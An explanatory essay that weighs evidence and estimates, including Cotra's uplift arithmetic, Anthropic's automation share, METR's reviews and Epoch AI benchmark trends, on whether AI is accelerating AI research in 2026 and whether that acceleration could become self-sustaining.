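Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the doubled pace to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If each supplied half of the old pace, and compute is still growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers are only one input to better algorithms, and if experiments matter as much as they do, research labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. A faster pace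 also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra estimates that AI's help to each researcher is about tenfold for October 2026, with a lot of uncertainty.

The squaring assumes that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. If Tadepalli is right that this compute rose along with labour, two or three times as much labour would have been enough at the start.

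The tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal emoji polls on Slack, where the average answer was that the best internal model made them 12 times faster. METR treats this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticized a more formal staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no.

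### What the developers report about automation

Anthropic's figure for August 2026 was 26%, up from 1% five months earlier, counting only work that AI did with high-level supervision. The figure appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 GovAI paper co-written by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others. OpenAI's spending on its own coding agents also rose. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

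A share like 26% does not measure how much of the old work AI has taken over. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Suppose a laboratory's people still do 100 units of work, and AI adds 35 units that nobody would have done before. AI's share is then 26%, though it has replaced nobody, and the extra units are probably worth less than the rest. The share also counts routine work and crucial decisions equally. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

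If the rise from 1% to 26% continues in a straight line, it reaches 100% in late 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two figures is already at 92% in January 2027. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasts, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes near full automation by the end of the year. These dates all assume that the remaining work resembles the work AI has already taken on.

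Anthropic's best-known figure is that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good as the old, the standard economic models all still imply that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive. In one simple version, code counts for a third of research output and everything else stays the same, so eight times the code doubles the output (2 is the cube root of 8). Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the result depends mostly on the one about code quality.

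Outside the leading laboratories, the gains look smaller and steadier. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. They estimated a larger gain in speed, threefold, presumably because AI helps most with less valuable tasks.

Developers can also choose how to word such results. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible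 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The same gain, arriving late

In a sceptical reply to METR on LessWrong (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), nostalgebraist accepts the speed-up but disputes its cause. On this account, the frontier's speed-up in 2024 was OpenAI's, because OpenAI was the first to train reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning and its models then made up most of the frontier. Anthropic's models had no such speed-up in 2024 but had one of about the same size, twofold, in late 2025. If AI assistance had added to the gain from reasoning, one might expect the frontier to move at four times its original pace by now. Instead each company has sped up once, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from reasoning that OpenAI had earlier.

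Epoch AI's scores for individual models allow a rough check. For each period, the next table shows the difference in score between the first and last model, divided by the time between them.

| Models | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2024 – September 2025 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February – September 2025 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2025 – November 2026 | 24 |
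| OpenAI's o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro | September 2024 – April 2026 | 16 |

Anthropic's pace rose 1.9-fold between the first row and the third, the same as METR's main estimate, though these scores come from public models and an index that Anthropic doesn't run. That makes it less likely that the result comes from Anthropic tuning its models to its own benchmarks, though developers can tune models to public benchmarks too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the possibility of such tuning after Mythos Preview, and also suggested that the model was simply larger than its predecessors, which might make the jump temporary.

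The second row shows that the size of the speedup depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's recent pace looks 2.8 times as fast when compared with a slow seven-month stretch in 2025. The last row doesn't fit nostalgebraist's explanation well. If Anthropic had only caught up with a method OpenAI already used, its pace should have ended up near OpenAI's 16 points a year, but it is well above that. OpenAI may also have sped up a second time. Epoch AI found in mid-November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2, which would mean a gain of about 12 points in under seven months, or about 22 a year. Each score is uncertain by a few points, so this is suggestive at best, but one would expect a second speedup at OpenAI if AI assistance were adding to the earlier gain.

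The temporary gain from reinforcement learning, described earlier, could still explain part of it, because a laboratory can move compute into reinforcement learning without raising its total compute. Epoch AI also noted that the 2024 break coincided with several changes made within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning, more compute for running models, and written reasoning, and a trend line can't be used to separate their effects.

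Totals can also mislead by speeding up when their parts are growing at steady rates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. A frontier made up of the best model from any company can bend upwards for much the same reason when the lead passes from one company to another.

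### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field soon after that, by 2030 and plausibly as early as 2027. METR's result is part of his evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, but the mathematics results of 2026 did more to change his mind.

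Patel thinks AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians mostly want new concepts and settle conjectures as a means to them, while AI laboratories want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Others were already using its central idea, attention, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have combined the existing ideas two years sooner. An AI that kept trying combinations of known ideas might find many that work.

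That is a good reason to expect a burst of progress, but a weaker reason to expect the burst to continue, because overlooked combinations can run out.

Cotra draws the more extreme conclusion that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR's data can't yet show whether it compounds, because a year of scores since the bend is too little to tell a steeper straight line from a curve that keeps getting steeper. Mowshowitz notes that published estimates rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 within weeks. This rise may not reflect acceleration, because the later estimates also included newer models and the uncertainty in each estimate is larger than the differences between them.

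*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones, though Anthropic redacted the details. Even if nothing stops acceleration during that year, returns to research could still be below one, in which case progress would slow again later.

The uplift figures can be roughly compared with the threshold of 15% per index point that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Suppose AI gave Anthropic's researchers no help at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and makes them ten times as productive now, and that the company's best internal model in October scored about as high as Fable 5.2. Productivity then rose by 7.5% per point over 32 points, which is half the threshold. Using the staff's own figure of 12 times raises this only to 8%. A self-sustaining loop is still possible,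 since the threshold could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%. But the calculation shows that AI can make researchers many times more productive while the loop is still short of the threshold.

Most of the views are consistent with METR's findings. Someone who expects a gradual start would predict that AI would double the pace of progress while people still made the important decisions. Those who expect bottlenecks can point out that, on Cotra's figures, ten times the labour brought only twice the progress, and Naam's comparison of benchmarks with actual use suggests that real work lags further behind. Those who expect feedback to take over see AI's growing contribution as the approach to the threshold. Cotra's arithmetic gives them some support, because AI's contribution must have grown throughout if it really kept the pace doubled for months.

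Some of that growth came from spending. OpenAI's heaviest users could use seven times as much AI labour by the end of the summer because the company was willing to run that much more of it. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not keep doing this. The GovAI paper says preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, which is a more confident claim than the public data support. It also recommends that governments place auditors in the leading companies and require those companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast AI is progressing and how they allocate their research spending. The spending figures matter most for the second claim, because outsiders could use them to start separating the effect of better AI from that of higher spending.
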